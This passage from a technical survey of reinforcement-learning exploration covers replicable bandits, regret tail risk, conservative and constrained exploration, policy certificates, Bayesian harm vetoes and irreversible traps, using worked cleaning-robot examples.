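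In this design, randomness makes the agent's behaviour more repeatable. The threshold is partly random, and both runs get the same one from their shared seed. Suppose the measured lead is 0.20 in one run and 0.21 in the other. The runs behave differently only if the threshold falls between those two values. If the seed sets it at random between 0.1 and 0.3, that happens 5 percent of the time. A fixed threshold that happened to equal the true lead would make two runs behave differently about half the time.

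The regret bounds for earlier replicable algorithms were K²/ρ² times those for UCB, where K is the number of arms and ρ is the chance of a mismatch. With two arms and ρ at 5 percent, that is 1,600 times. Komiyama and colleagues show that replicability can instead add a term to the bound, one that grows so slowly with the number of rounds that it becomes negligible in long enough runs. But by their rule of thumb, a two-armed problem would need about 10^641 rounds for that to happen with ρ at 5 percent, and about 1.4 billion with ρ at 30 percent.

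In two simulated problems of 10,000 rounds, their more general algorithm had regret of 626 and 683, while UCB1 had 338 and 114. They also prove a lower bound for two arms in which the added regret grows nearly as fast as 1/ρ², so halving ρ, the chance of a mismatch, roughly quadruples the added regret.

*Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) applies the definition to problems where actions have costs as well as rewards. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) criticises the definition's reliance on a shared seed and uses a looser one, which only requires policies from different runs to be close. The looser definition may suit an overseer who cares more about the general pattern of behaviour than the exact order of actions.

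### What carries over to MDPs

A bandit is an MDP with one state, so the trade-off between regret and instability also limits any MDP method that achieves low regret on bandits. With a single state and one-step episodes, PSRL reduces to Thompson sampling and is equally unstable. The theorems on UCB1 and Thompson sampling do not describe how much UCRL2 or PSRL varies in an MDP with many states, where one different choice can lead the agent to different states.

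There are replicability results for larger MDPs. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a replicable version of R-max, an optimistic method that treats actions it has rarely tried as if they gave the maximum reward. The number of samples the original R-max needs grows like S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The bound for the replicable version includes a term that grows like S⁷A⁷/ρ². With 20 states and 4 actions, S²A is 1,600 and S⁷A⁷ is about 21 trillion.

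*From Generative to Episodic* (2025) brings the dependence on states and actions back down to S²A, but its bound grows with the eleventh power of the episode length. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for at least one class of replicable algorithms, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/ρ².

In these MDP results, replicability means that two runs end with the same policy. The agent could still explore differently in each run, which matters if exploration can do harm. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers the full record of what the agent does while learning, with the aim that nearly every run matches one of a limited list of possible records. If the list were short enough, an overseer could check each record in advance.

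### When equally good actions differ in other ways

When two actions are equally good, every split between them has zero regret. If their average rewards differ by 0.01, even choosing the worse one in all 10,000 rounds gives a regret of only 100. But the split can matter a lot to people whose interests the reward leaves out. Chen and Lu give the example of a platform that uses a bandit algorithm to decide whose content to show. Two equally popular creators could get very different amounts of traffic by chance, and one of them might give up.

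The cleaning robot from earlier can reach the kitchen through a door or past a shelf of glasses. Suppose both routes always earn a reward of 1, and the robot breaks a glass once in every 1,000 trips past the shelf. Over 10,000 trips, UCB1 goes past the shelf 5,000 times and breaks about five glasses. Thompson sampling also breaks five on average, but it goes past the shelf more than 9,000 times in a tenth of runs and fewer than 1,000 times in another tenth.

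An owner who tests one Thompson sampling robot and sees it nearly always use the door therefore learns little about the next robot of the same model. Watching each robot for a while is more informative, because behaviour varies between runs but soon settles within a run. By the formula for arms that always give a reward of 1, the share of the first hundred trips that go past the shelf predicts the long-run share with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. UCB1's behaviour is easier to learn from a single test, though it includes going past the shelf half the time.

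The owner could set the reward to 0 instead of 1 for any trip that breaks a glass. This lowers the average reward of the shelf route by only 0.001, so the two routes are nearly tied under UCB1. By the earlier equation, the robot would still go past the shelf on about 49 percent of its 10,000 trips. Thompson sampling responds more strongly to a rare failure. If the robot has used each route 1,000 times and broken one glass, it has about a 25 percent chance of choosing the shelf route next, compared with 50 percent if nothing had broken.

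## How badly can an unlucky run go?

Regret is highest in runs where one arm is clearly better and the agent spends nearly all its time on the other. Expected regret averages these runs with the good ones, so it doesn't show how often the bad ones happen.

The upper tail of the regret distribution gives the probability that a run's regret exceeds some large value x. A high-probability bound such as UCRL2's bounds this probability at only one value of x.

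### One run in a million

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms tuned to minimise expected regret. In the long run, such an algorithm pulls each inferior arm only as often as the lower limit for bandits requires. Thompson sampling achieves this for several standard kinds of reward, as does KL-UCB, a version of UCB that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to decide which averages are still plausible. UCB1 explores more, so it is not optimised in their sense.

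For normally distributed rewards and most other continuous ones, they prove that every optimised algorithm has

P(more than x pulls of the second-best arm) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small power of T and nearly T. The theorem covers both optimism and posterior sampling. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so the true probability could be several times higher or lower. At the top of the range, the agent has a chance of order 1/T of losing an amount proportional to T.

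Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between two arms is also 1, and T is a million. An ordinary run has a regret of about 2 ln T, or 28, give or take 10. If one run in a million has a regret of a million, it adds only 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1 to the expected regret. But it adds 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 1,000,000 to the mean squared regret, while the ordinary runs add about 900. A designer who simulated the agent 10,000 times would have a one percent chance of seeing such a run.

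### Why bad luck lasts

With normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, KL-UCB gives each arm the same score as UCB1: the arm's average plus √(2 ln t / n). Suppose that after ten pulls the best arm's average is 1.5 below the other arm's. The agent stops pulling the best arm, and so can't discover its mistake, until the arm's bonus has grown enough to make up the difference, at around round 97,000. If the difference is 1.7, the agent returns to the best arm at around round 2 million.

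A rough calculation shows where 1/T comes from. An arm that is behind by d after n pulls is not pulled again for about exp(nd²/2) rounds. If the two true averages are close, the probability of such a bad start is about exp(−nd²/2), which is one divided by that number of rounds. A bad start that keeps the arm from being pulled for T rounds therefore has a probability of about 1/T. A larger gap between the true averages makes the bad start less likely but hardly changes the rate in long runs.

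Thompson sampling has no bonus that grows with time, but it leads to the same result. In each round, the probability of drawing a value high enough to make up the difference is about exp(−nd²/2), so the agent waits about exp(nd²/2) rounds for such a draw.

The opposite mistake, overrating an inferior arm, is far less dangerous. The agent would need misleading rewards from about T pulls to waste T rounds on that arm, whereas misleading rewards from a number of pulls proportional to ln T are enough to make it neglect the best arm. Fan and Glynn prove that when an optimised algorithm has very high regret, the inferior arm's average reward is almost certainly accurate. An overseer who checked the results of the arm the agent keeps pulling would therefore find nothing wrong, because the misleading data are a few old results from the best arm.

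The tail is thinner when rewards are 0 or 1, because the worst possible start is an unbroken series of failures. With success rates of 60 and 50 percent, if the better arm's first 20 pulls all fail, KL-UCB does not try it again for about a million rounds. The probability of 20 such failures is 0.4²⁰, about one in 90 million. As the two success rates get closer, the tail's decay rate returns towards 1/T. For these rewards, Fan and Glynn prove a lower limit on the tail of any optimised algorithm, including Thompson sampling, and show that KL-UCB's tail matches it.

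### When the reward model is slightly wrong

These calculations assume that the agent knows how noisy the rewards are. If their variance is v times what the agent assumes, the probability of a bad start rises to about exp(−nd²/(2v)), but the wait stays the same. A loss proportional to T then has a probability of about T^(−1/v). Fan and Glynn prove this for KL-UCB with normal rewards and state that it also holds for Thompson sampling.

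If the true standard deviation is 10 percent higher than assumed, v, the ratio of the true variance to the assumed variance, is 1.21. Over a million rounds, the probability of an unlucky run then rises from about one in a million to about one in 91,000. If the true variance is double what the agent assumes, the probability is about one in 1,000. With a gap of 1, these runs add about 1,000 to an expected regret that would otherwise be about 28. Expected regret then grows roughly like √T or faster, rather than like ln T, as the designer expected.

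Rewards that come in streaks also make a very large loss more likely, even when the agent is right about how they vary overall. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that succeeds 80 percent of the time and another that succeeds 70 percent. If successive rewards are independent, KL-UCB's probability of a very large loss over a million rounds is about one in 110 million. If the best arm instead succeeds 87.5 percent of the time after a success and 50 percent after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80 percent, but the probability rises to about one in 3,000. An owner whose bad moods last for several of the robot's attempts could produce streaks like these.

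The theorem for streaks covers KL-UCB. They conjecture that optimised algorithms in general have the property on which its lower limit depends.

### Exploring more to thin the tail

To make large losses less likely, Fan and Glynn propose multiplying the ln t in KL-UCB's bonus by 1 + b. The agent then returns sooner to an arm that started badly, so it takes a worse start to keep the agent away for T rounds. The probability of a loss proportional to T falls to about T^(−(1+b)) or less, but the agent is expected to pull each inferior arm 1 + b times as often.

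In the example with a gap of 1, setting b to 1 raises expected regret from about 28 to 55. But the probability of a loss of a million falls from about one in a million to one in a trillion, and the contribution of such runs to the mean squared regret falls from a million to 1. Expected regret also still grows like ln T if the agent underestimates the variance by a factor of up to 1 + b. In simulations of 7,000 rounds with b between 0 and 0.75, the tails of the regret distribution followed the predicted rates.

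UCB1 already has a margin of this kind. Independent rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, but UCB1's bonus is large enough for a variance of 1. This corresponds to b = 3, so the probability that UCB1 loses an amount proportional to T falls at least as fast as about 1/T⁴. The extra exploration makes disastrous runs much rarer, though it looks wasteful if the designer considers only expected regret.

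The proof for the modified bonus covers only optimism. The result on misjudged variance suggests that a similar remedy would work for Thompson sampling with normal rewards. An agent that assumes twice the true variance should have a tail of about 1/T². Halder and colleagues widen the agent's draws in the same way to make its behaviour steadier.

Every method must explore more to get this protection. Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm whose regret tail falls like T^(−(1+b)) in every environment must, on average, pull inferior arms at least 1 + b times as often as an optimised one. This limit applies to both optimism and posterior sampling.

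### The best possible trade-off

A designer may want a much thinner tail, in which the probability of a loss proportional to T falls exponentially with some power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, work out what the designer must give up to get it.

Take an environment A and an environment B that differ only in arm 1, which is the best arm in A and the worse one in B. An agent with low regret in B must give up on arm 1 after a few pulls. In A, a few unlucky pulls can make arm 1 look as it does in B, and the agent will give up on it there too. For long runs, this leads to the limit

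ln P(large regret in A) ≥ −C × (expected regret in B),

where C depends on the arms and the noise. If C were 1, an expected regret of 14 in B would mean a probability of at least about one in a million in A. An expected regret of 28 would allow about one in a trillion, and 1,000 would allow one in 10⁴³⁴.

The limit applies to any algorithm, whether it uses optimism or posterior sampling. If an algorithm's expected regret grows only like ln T in every environment, its probability of a loss proportional to T can't shrink faster than some power of 1/T. An algorithm that makes such losses exponentially unlikely must have expected regret that grows like a power of T, even in easy environments.

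Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe the full trade-off using two exponents, α and β. The agent's worst-case expected regret grows like T^α, with α at least 1/2, and its expected regret in any fixed environment grows like T^β, with β no larger than α. The table shows the thinnest tail such an agent can have, measured by −ln P(regret > x) for large x, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Higher values mean large losses are rarer.

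| | Agent knows T | Agent doesn't know T |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | T^β | x^β |
| Worst environment | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |

Suppose α and β are both 1/2, the run lasts a million rounds, and the loss is 10,000. In a fixed environment, the value is 1,000 if the agent knows how long the run will be and 100 if it doesn't. In the worst environment, the value is 10 whether or not the agent knows this.

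They also give algorithms that reach these limits. When T is known, the agent pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is below another's by more than their two margins of error combined. The margin of error around each average is the smaller of

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and η₂ √(T^β ln T / n),

where K is the number of arms, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and the designer chooses η₁ and η₂. The second margin applies at first. It is much wider than UCB1's bonus, so a bad start is very unlikely to eliminate the best arm. The first margin takes over later and shrinks faster, which limits the time the agent spends on inferior arms. If β is above zero, misjudging the noise doesn't change how fast expected regret grows.

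When T is unknown, a version of UCB achieves the same result. This version is optimistic, but the algorithm for known T is not, because it uses margins of error only to rule out arms and pulls the remaining ones equally often. Neither algorithm uses posterior sampling.

With β at 1/2, expected regret over a million rounds is on the order of 1,000, compared with about 28 for an optimised algorithm in the earlier example. Fan and Glynn's remedy adds far less regret and still makes disastrous runs very rare. The stronger protection makes more sense when the designer knows little about how noisy the rewards are.

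### More general rewards

Fan and Glynn's exact results for correctly modelled rewards assume that the rewards come from a family of distributions with one unknown number, such as a success rate. Panda and Agrawal (2026) remove this restriction in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They study KL_inf-UCB, which scores each arm by the highest average compatible with all its observed rewards, without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape.

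They prove that the probability of pulling the second-best arm more than x times is at most about 1/x. The bound holds for any rewards within a known range, and for occasionally extreme rewards if the designer knows a suitable limit on how extreme they tend to be. For rewards from a known finite list, such as ratings of one to five stars, they find the exact rate at which this probability falls as x grows. For other rewards within a known range, the probability may fall faster than their bound.

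The lower limit they prove applies to every algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret, including posterior-sampling ones. They prove the upper bounds only for their optimistic algorithm and leave Thompson sampling to future work.

### Regret tails in MDPs

Khodadadian and Moharrami believe their paper, *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the first to analyse the whole regret tail in episodic MDPs. They study a version of UCBVI that knows the rewards but has to learn the transition probabilities. Its bonus grows with K^α, where K is now the number of episodes and α is a parameter between 0 and 1, whereas the original bonus grows only logarithmically. They assume that the best action in each state beats every inferior one by at least some fixed gap.

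They bound expected regret by a quantity that grows like

H³SA(S + K^α) / gap,

where H is the length of an episode. Above this level, their bound on the probability of a regret of x first falls like exp(−x²/(H³K)), then levels off at about exp(−K^α). A higher α thins the extreme tail but raises the bound on expected regret, much as in bandits. They prove a similar result for optimistic Q-learning.

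The constants are again very large. For the original cleaning robot, the smallest gap is 0.2, the difference between cleaning the hallway and pushing the door at the last step. With α set to 1/2 and the bonus's other setting at 1, the bound gives no information until the robot has completed about 11 billion episodes. The paper's proof sketch has H⁶ where the theorem has H³, so the true figure could be higher.

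These MDP results cover only optimistic algorithms. On a bandit, PSRL has the same heavy regret tail as Thompson sampling. None of these papers bounds PSRL's regret tail in MDPs with several states.

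## Can limits be set on exploration in advance?

A regret bound limits an agent's total loss but doesn't restrict what it tries along the way. Designers can restrict exploration directly by requiring the agent to avoid falling behind a policy they already trust, report how badly its next policy could perform before using it, keep a separate measure of danger under a limit, or submit each action to a check that can block it. Each approach requires knowledge or data that plain optimism and posterior sampling don't need.

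### Exploring on a budget

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy that already works tolerably well, which they call the baseline. The agent may explore as long as it never falls far behind the baseline. In tasks with episodes, the condition after every episode k is

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × V(baseline),

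where V is a policy's expected reward per episode, π_j is the policy the agent used in episode j, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the designer is willing to risk.

Suppose the cleaning robot's baseline is to clean the hallway, which earns 1 per episode, and α is 0.1. At first, the robot can't rule out that an episode of pushing the door will earn nothing. Nine episodes of cleaning earn 9, and the condition requires 9 after ten episodes, so the robot can push the door in the tenth. If its data later show that pushing earns at least 0.5 per episode, each episode of pushing falls at most 0.4 short of the required 0.9, and each episode of cleaning exceeds it by 0.1. The robot can then explore in one episode out of five. Once it can guarantee that pushing earns at least 0.9 per episode, it can explore all the time.

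An agent can also save up its budget. After 1,000 episodes in the hallway, the robot could spend 111 episodes in a row earning nothing. The condition limits average loss at every point in the run, but not how bad any one episode can be.

The condition applies to expected rewards because no agent could meet it if it applied to actual rewards. Even the best policy sometimes falls behind the baseline through bad luck.

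For tasks without resets, Garcelon and colleagues modify UCRL2. Their agent computes an optimistic policy as usual, then uses the same confidence set to find the lowest average reward that this policy could plausibly get. If the agent would stay within its budget even with that reward for a whole UCRL2 episode, it follows the optimistic policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline. Each episode can last at most one step longer than the previous one, so the agent can calculate in advance how much of the budget an episode might use.

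Going back to the baseline doesn't undo the agent's exploration, which may have left it in a state where the baseline also does badly. The proof therefore assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which rules out traps. This assumption is so demanding that, without resets, even the cleaning robot's floor violates it, because a robot that always cleans never leaves the hallway. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a proof could do without it.

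Under this assumption, regret still grows like √T. The experiment used a stock-control problem in which the best policy earned 0.603 per step and the baseline 0.565. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the agent followed the baseline at first, then mixed in optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It always met the condition, whereas ordinary UCRL2 learned faster but often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

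### Announcing how bad the next policy could be

Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, leave the agent free to explore but make it issue a warning first. Before each episode k, the agent publishes its policy π_k and a number ε_k, the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every episode,

V(best policy) − V(π_k) ≤ ε_k.

Unlike a regret bound, a certificate covers the next episode specifically, so an overseer can step in before it starts.

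The ORLC algorithm first calculates optimistic values, much as UCBVI does, and chooses the policy that maximises them. It then repeats the calculation for that policy, subtracting the margins of error instead of adding them. The optimistic value is an upper limit on what the best policy is worth, and the pessimistic value is a lower limit on what the chosen policy is worth. The difference between them, called the certificate, therefore limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Early on, the robot's values might be 4.2 and 0.7, which gives a certificate of 3.5. With more data they might be 3.3 and 2.9, which reduces the certificate to 0.4.

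An optimistic agent already has the upper value, so the certificate takes little extra computing. A posterior-sampling agent would have to calculate both values separately, because a sampled world can be worse than the real one.

Dann and colleagues also limit how often certificates can be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

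where H is the length of an episode. The constants are large here too. For the two-room robot with δ at 0.05, one term in the margin stays above 5, the most an episode can earn, until the robot has tried an action about 3,000 times in a given room.

Dann and colleagues ran a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five-step episodes. The rewards depended on background information that changed from episode to episode, as it would if each episode involved a different customer. Halfway through the four million episodes, they changed the distribution of this information. The agent's true shortfall and its certificates both jumped. The correlation between the two was 0.94, so an overseer who saw only the certificates would have noticed the drop in performance.

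A certificate describes expected reward, so a policy with a good certificate can still have a disastrous episode. It also doesn't restrict the agent unless someone acts on it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the operator deploy a policy only when its certificate is below a chosen tolerance, and collect more data otherwise. Certificates are largest at the start, when the agent has no data, so an operator who follows this rule needs another source of data, such as a simulator or a baseline policy.

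### Hopeful about reward, wary of cost

Budgets and certificates measure behaviour only by reward. A constrained MDP adds the limit on average cost described earlier. Each action in each state has a cost, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most C. The agent must use a safe policy in every episode, including the first, although it doesn't know which policies are safe.

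Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, give the agent one policy that they know to be safe, with an expected cost C_b below the limit. The agent follows this baseline for a set number of episodes. After that, before each episode, it calculates two figures for every state and action:

assumed cost = average observed cost + m₁ + H × m₂

assumed reward = average observed reward + (3H × m₁ + H² × m₂) / (C − C_b)

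Here m₁ is the margin of error for costs and rewards, and m₂ is the margin for where the action leads. Both shrink as the agent repeats the action. (The original minimises a second cost instead of maximising reward, so its signs are reversed.)

The agent then searches for a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities in its confidence set, as UCRL2 does. It picks the pair with the highest assumed reward among those whose assumed cost is at most C. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, can solve this problem.

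The same margins appear in both formulas, so an action that the agent has rarely tried is rated as both more rewarding and more dangerous than its record indicates. Optimism therefore makes the agent more likely to try the action, while the cost limit makes it less likely to.

Favourable transition probabilities could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the term H × m₂ in the assumed cost prevents this. Bura and colleagues show that choosing them can understate a policy's expected cost by at most the sum of these terms along its path.

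Suppose each push may scratch the door, and the owner allows an average of 0.5 scratches per episode. So far, one push in ten has left a scratch, with a total margin of 0.3. For simplicity, assume the robot already knows that a push opens the door half of the time. Its best policy makes an average of 1.875 pushes per episode. Adding the margin to the observed rate gives 0.4 scratches per push, or 0.75 per episode, which is over the limit. An agent that was optimistic about scratches would subtract the margin instead and assume there would be none.

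The cautious robot can still push in a randomly chosen two thirds of episodes, since this brings its average assumed cost from 0.75 down to the limit of 0.5. When the margin falls to 0.1, the assumed cost of pushing is 0.375, so the robot can push in every episode. The best policy for a constrained problem often requires such randomness, so a limit on cost can make the agent's next action harder to predict.

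Randomness also lets the agent explore beyond a baseline that never touches the door, because it can try an unknown action with a probability small enough to keep the average cost within the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes a safe policy with a less certain one in this way, and proves that no policy the agent uses breaks the limit, even when an opponent chooses the rewards. If the safe policy has a cost of 0.1, the other policy might have a cost of 2.1 and the limit is 0.5, the agent must choose the safe one at least 80 percent of the time. An episode that uses the other policy can still have a cost of 2.1, because the limit applies only to the average.

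DOPE's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it uses is safe. With the same probability, its regret over K episodes grows at most like

S × H³ × √(A × K) / (C − C_b),

apart from logarithms. Halving the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit doubles this bound and quadruples the bound on the length of the opening phase. That phase can be long. Take the two-room robot with a cost-free baseline, a limit of 0.5, a million steps and a failure probability of 5 percent. By the formulas above, it would clean the hallway for about 18,500 episodes before even the baseline passed the test. At that point, a single push that it had never tried would carry an assumed cost of about 960.

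Bura and colleagues simulated a wireless base station that sends video to a device. The agent had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using a fast connection for at most half of the steps on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE stayed within the limit and its regret soon slowed to √K growth. A purely optimistic method learned faster but broke the limit many times. OptPess-LP, an earlier cautious method that is optimistic about reward but not about transitions, followed its baseline for so long that its regret kept growing at a constant rate. DOPE's optimism about transitions seems to make up for some of the exploration that caution prevents.

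### From small tables to a race car

DOPE keeps counts for every state, which makes it impractical for large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that can be described by linear formulas in d known features. The agent falls back on the safe policy only while it is unsure how safe that policy is, and the number of such episodes grows with the logarithm of K. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The regret bound still grows like √K, but with a factor of √(d⁵H⁸).

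Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, handle continuous states such as positions and speeds. In their method, SOOPER, the agent can hand control to a cautious policy at any point in an episode. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + worst plausible cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy.

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 5, an agent that has incurred a cost of 2 can take an action whose worst plausible later cost is 2.5. If it has already incurred 3.2 and the worst plausible later cost is 2.1, it must hand over. (The method gives later costs less weight, which this example ignores.)

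The agent plans its exploration inside a learned model of the environment. In this model, an episode ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives as reward a low estimate of what that policy would earn from then on. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better. As in DOPE, uncertainty has two opposite effects. The agent adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the reward when it plans, and another multiple to the cost when it checks for danger.

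Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit. The proof assumes that the agent's error margins are reliable and that it has a bound on how sharply the environment can respond to a small change in action. Their practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several neural networks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

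The practical version still stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from an inaccurate simulator. The method also trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and finished with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The method needs someone to reset the car after each attempt, and the paper leaves learning without resets to future work.

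Safe-set methods apply the limit to each state instead of to an average. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent uses lower confidence bounds to certify states as safe, moves only between those states, and adds new ones as it gathers better data. This keeps its actions within a stated set, provided the confidence bounds are right. In a grid world, the method performed as well as an earlier one, expanded the safe set faster and used much less computing time.

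*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to correct overly conservative exploration by combining a high estimate of reward with a low estimate of cost. Both estimates draw the agent to uncertain places, so it loses the protection that DOPE gets from assuming the worst about cost.

### Vetoing actions that might do harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action against the agent's posterior. The posterior covers a list of theories, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The check vetoes the action if any theory that is still credible puts that probability above a threshold.

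To decide which theories are credible, rank them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the credible set if

its posterior probability ≥ α × (its own probability + the probabilities of all theories ranked above it),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the robot is about to squeeze past the shelf of glasses and has four theories about what will happen.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
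|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α at 0.04, theories A, B and C are credible, but D isn't, because 0.02 is less than 0.04 × 1. The worst case is therefore 30 percent, which exceeds a threshold of 10 percent, so the move is vetoed. Averaging over all four theories gives 5.3 percent, which is below the threshold, so the move would be allowed. An optimistic agent would act on theory A, and a posterior-sampling agent would draw A or B nine times out of ten.

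Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the credible theories,

provided that α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof relies on the fact that data rarely mislead a Bayesian agent badly about the true theory. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Otherwise, the posterior always stays above α. Because the probabilities in the ranking can't add up to more than 1, the true theory then stays in the credible set, so the worst case in that set is at least as bad as the truth. This holds even when the agent's own choices determine what data it sees.

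The condition can be hard to meet. If the robot's four theories were equally likely at the start, then with α set to 0.04 the bound could fail with a probability of just over 16 percent. Reducing that to 1 percent requires α to be below 0.0025. Theory D then counts as credible, and the worst case rises to 90 percent. With 1,000 equally likely theories, the same 1 percent would require α to be below 0.00001. If the prior gives the true theory zero probability, there is no guarantee.

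Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a ten-armed bandit in which an arm exploded and ended the episode if its reward was too high. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 possible reward patterns was true. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting. When α was close to 0, the check blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the check blocked few actions. For values in between, the check did about as well as averaging over the theories.

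Even a check that used the true probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10 percent risk per pull. Twenty-five pulls at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion. To keep the risk below 1 percent over the whole episode, the threshold would have to be about 0.04 percent per pull.

A veto also stops the agent from collecting evidence that might show the action is harmless. If a false theory implies that a harmless action is dangerous, the action could therefore stay blocked indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

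### Who supplies the safe policy and the danger signal?

One objection to these methods is that they assume much of what the agent was supposed to learn, since someone has to provide a safe starting point and a way of recognising danger.

Bura and colleagues argue that an agent with no knowledge can't avoid unsafe policies from the first episode, so any method that promises this must assume a safe policy to start from. That policy needn't perform well. In their experiments, less cautious starting policies reduced regret only slightly. Garcelon and colleagues argue that a company usually has a policy in use already, along with records of how well it performs. Wendl and colleagues train their starting policy from recorded data or a simulator and make it cautious enough to allow for errors in either. Assuming a safe starting policy is reasonable for a warehouse or a race car, where somebody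 has done the job before. It is less reasonable in a new situation, where the records may not show how the old policy will behave.

Methods that assume less give weaker guarantees. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) requires only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it. It lets the agent break the limit while exploring but bounds the total violation. *SHAPO* (2026) trains neural-network agents that start from a random policy. Such agents can't be guaranteed to avoid rare, very costly runs, so it aims to reduce the number of these runs and the total cost of training.

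The part of the objection about the danger signal is harder to answer. DOPE learns costs from experience, but somebody must first decide what counts as a cost and measure it. A cost signal can leave out broken glasses just as a reward can. Wendl and colleagues see an advantage in keeping cost separate from reward, because the agent then can't make up for harmful behaviour by earning more reward, but this helps only with harms that the cost signal includes.

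In Bengio and colleagues' approach, the agent can hold several interpretations of "harm" in its posterior and act on the most cautious credible one, so the designer doesn't have to write down a rule. The approach still needs some process that produces information about harm, which they leave to future work.

The analysis also covers the case where the process that records harm can fail. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both stay in the credible set until the first recording failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the check can veto the first attempt to tamper.

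## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent using optimism or posterior sampling learns that an action is a mistake by taking it, which works only if the agent can carry on afterwards. A trap is a situation from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. When traps are possible, no method can guarantee low regret.

### Two doors

*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) cites an example of Hutter's in which one action leads to the highest reward forever and another to the lowest. Suppose the cleaning robot faces two doors that look the same. One leads to a room where it will earn 1 per step for the rest of its run, and the other opens onto a lift shaft, where it will fall and never earn anything again. The left door is the fatal one in world A, and the right door is in world B.

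The robot has seen nothing that could tell the two worlds apart, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is pT in world A and (1 − p)T in world B. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. Learning can't help, because the robot gets data that distinguish the worlds only after it has chosen. If it can also earn 0.2 per step by staying in the hallway, it loses 0.8 per step in both worlds, which is more than the average of 0.5 it would lose by tossing a coin to choose a direction.

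An optimistic agent values both doors at 1 per step, because each could be worth that much. If it always breaks ties by choosing the left door, its regret is zero in world B and T in world A. Posterior sampling with an even prior has an expected regret of T/2 in each world.

The two methods also make poor use of an uneven prior. Suppose the right door is fatal with probability 0.9. An agent that went left would lose 0.1T on average. A posterior-sampling agent draws the less probable world one time in ten and goes right, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1T + 0.1 × 0.9T = 0.18T. The optimistic agent ignores these probabilities as long as both worlds are in its confidence set.

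### Where the usual bounds break down

UCRL2's regret bound is infinite here, because no route leads from the shaft back to the hallway. The episodic bounds hold only if somebody puts the robot back in front of the doors every H steps, so that it loses at most H in reward from a fall. Without these resets, the whole run is one episode and H equals T. Even the lowest rate for episodic tasks, √(HSAT), then becomes T√(SA), which is more than the robot could lose.

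The proof fails at the step that counts visits, because the robot can try a fatal door only once, and after that mistake it loses the rest of the run.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of the field avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. They warn that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

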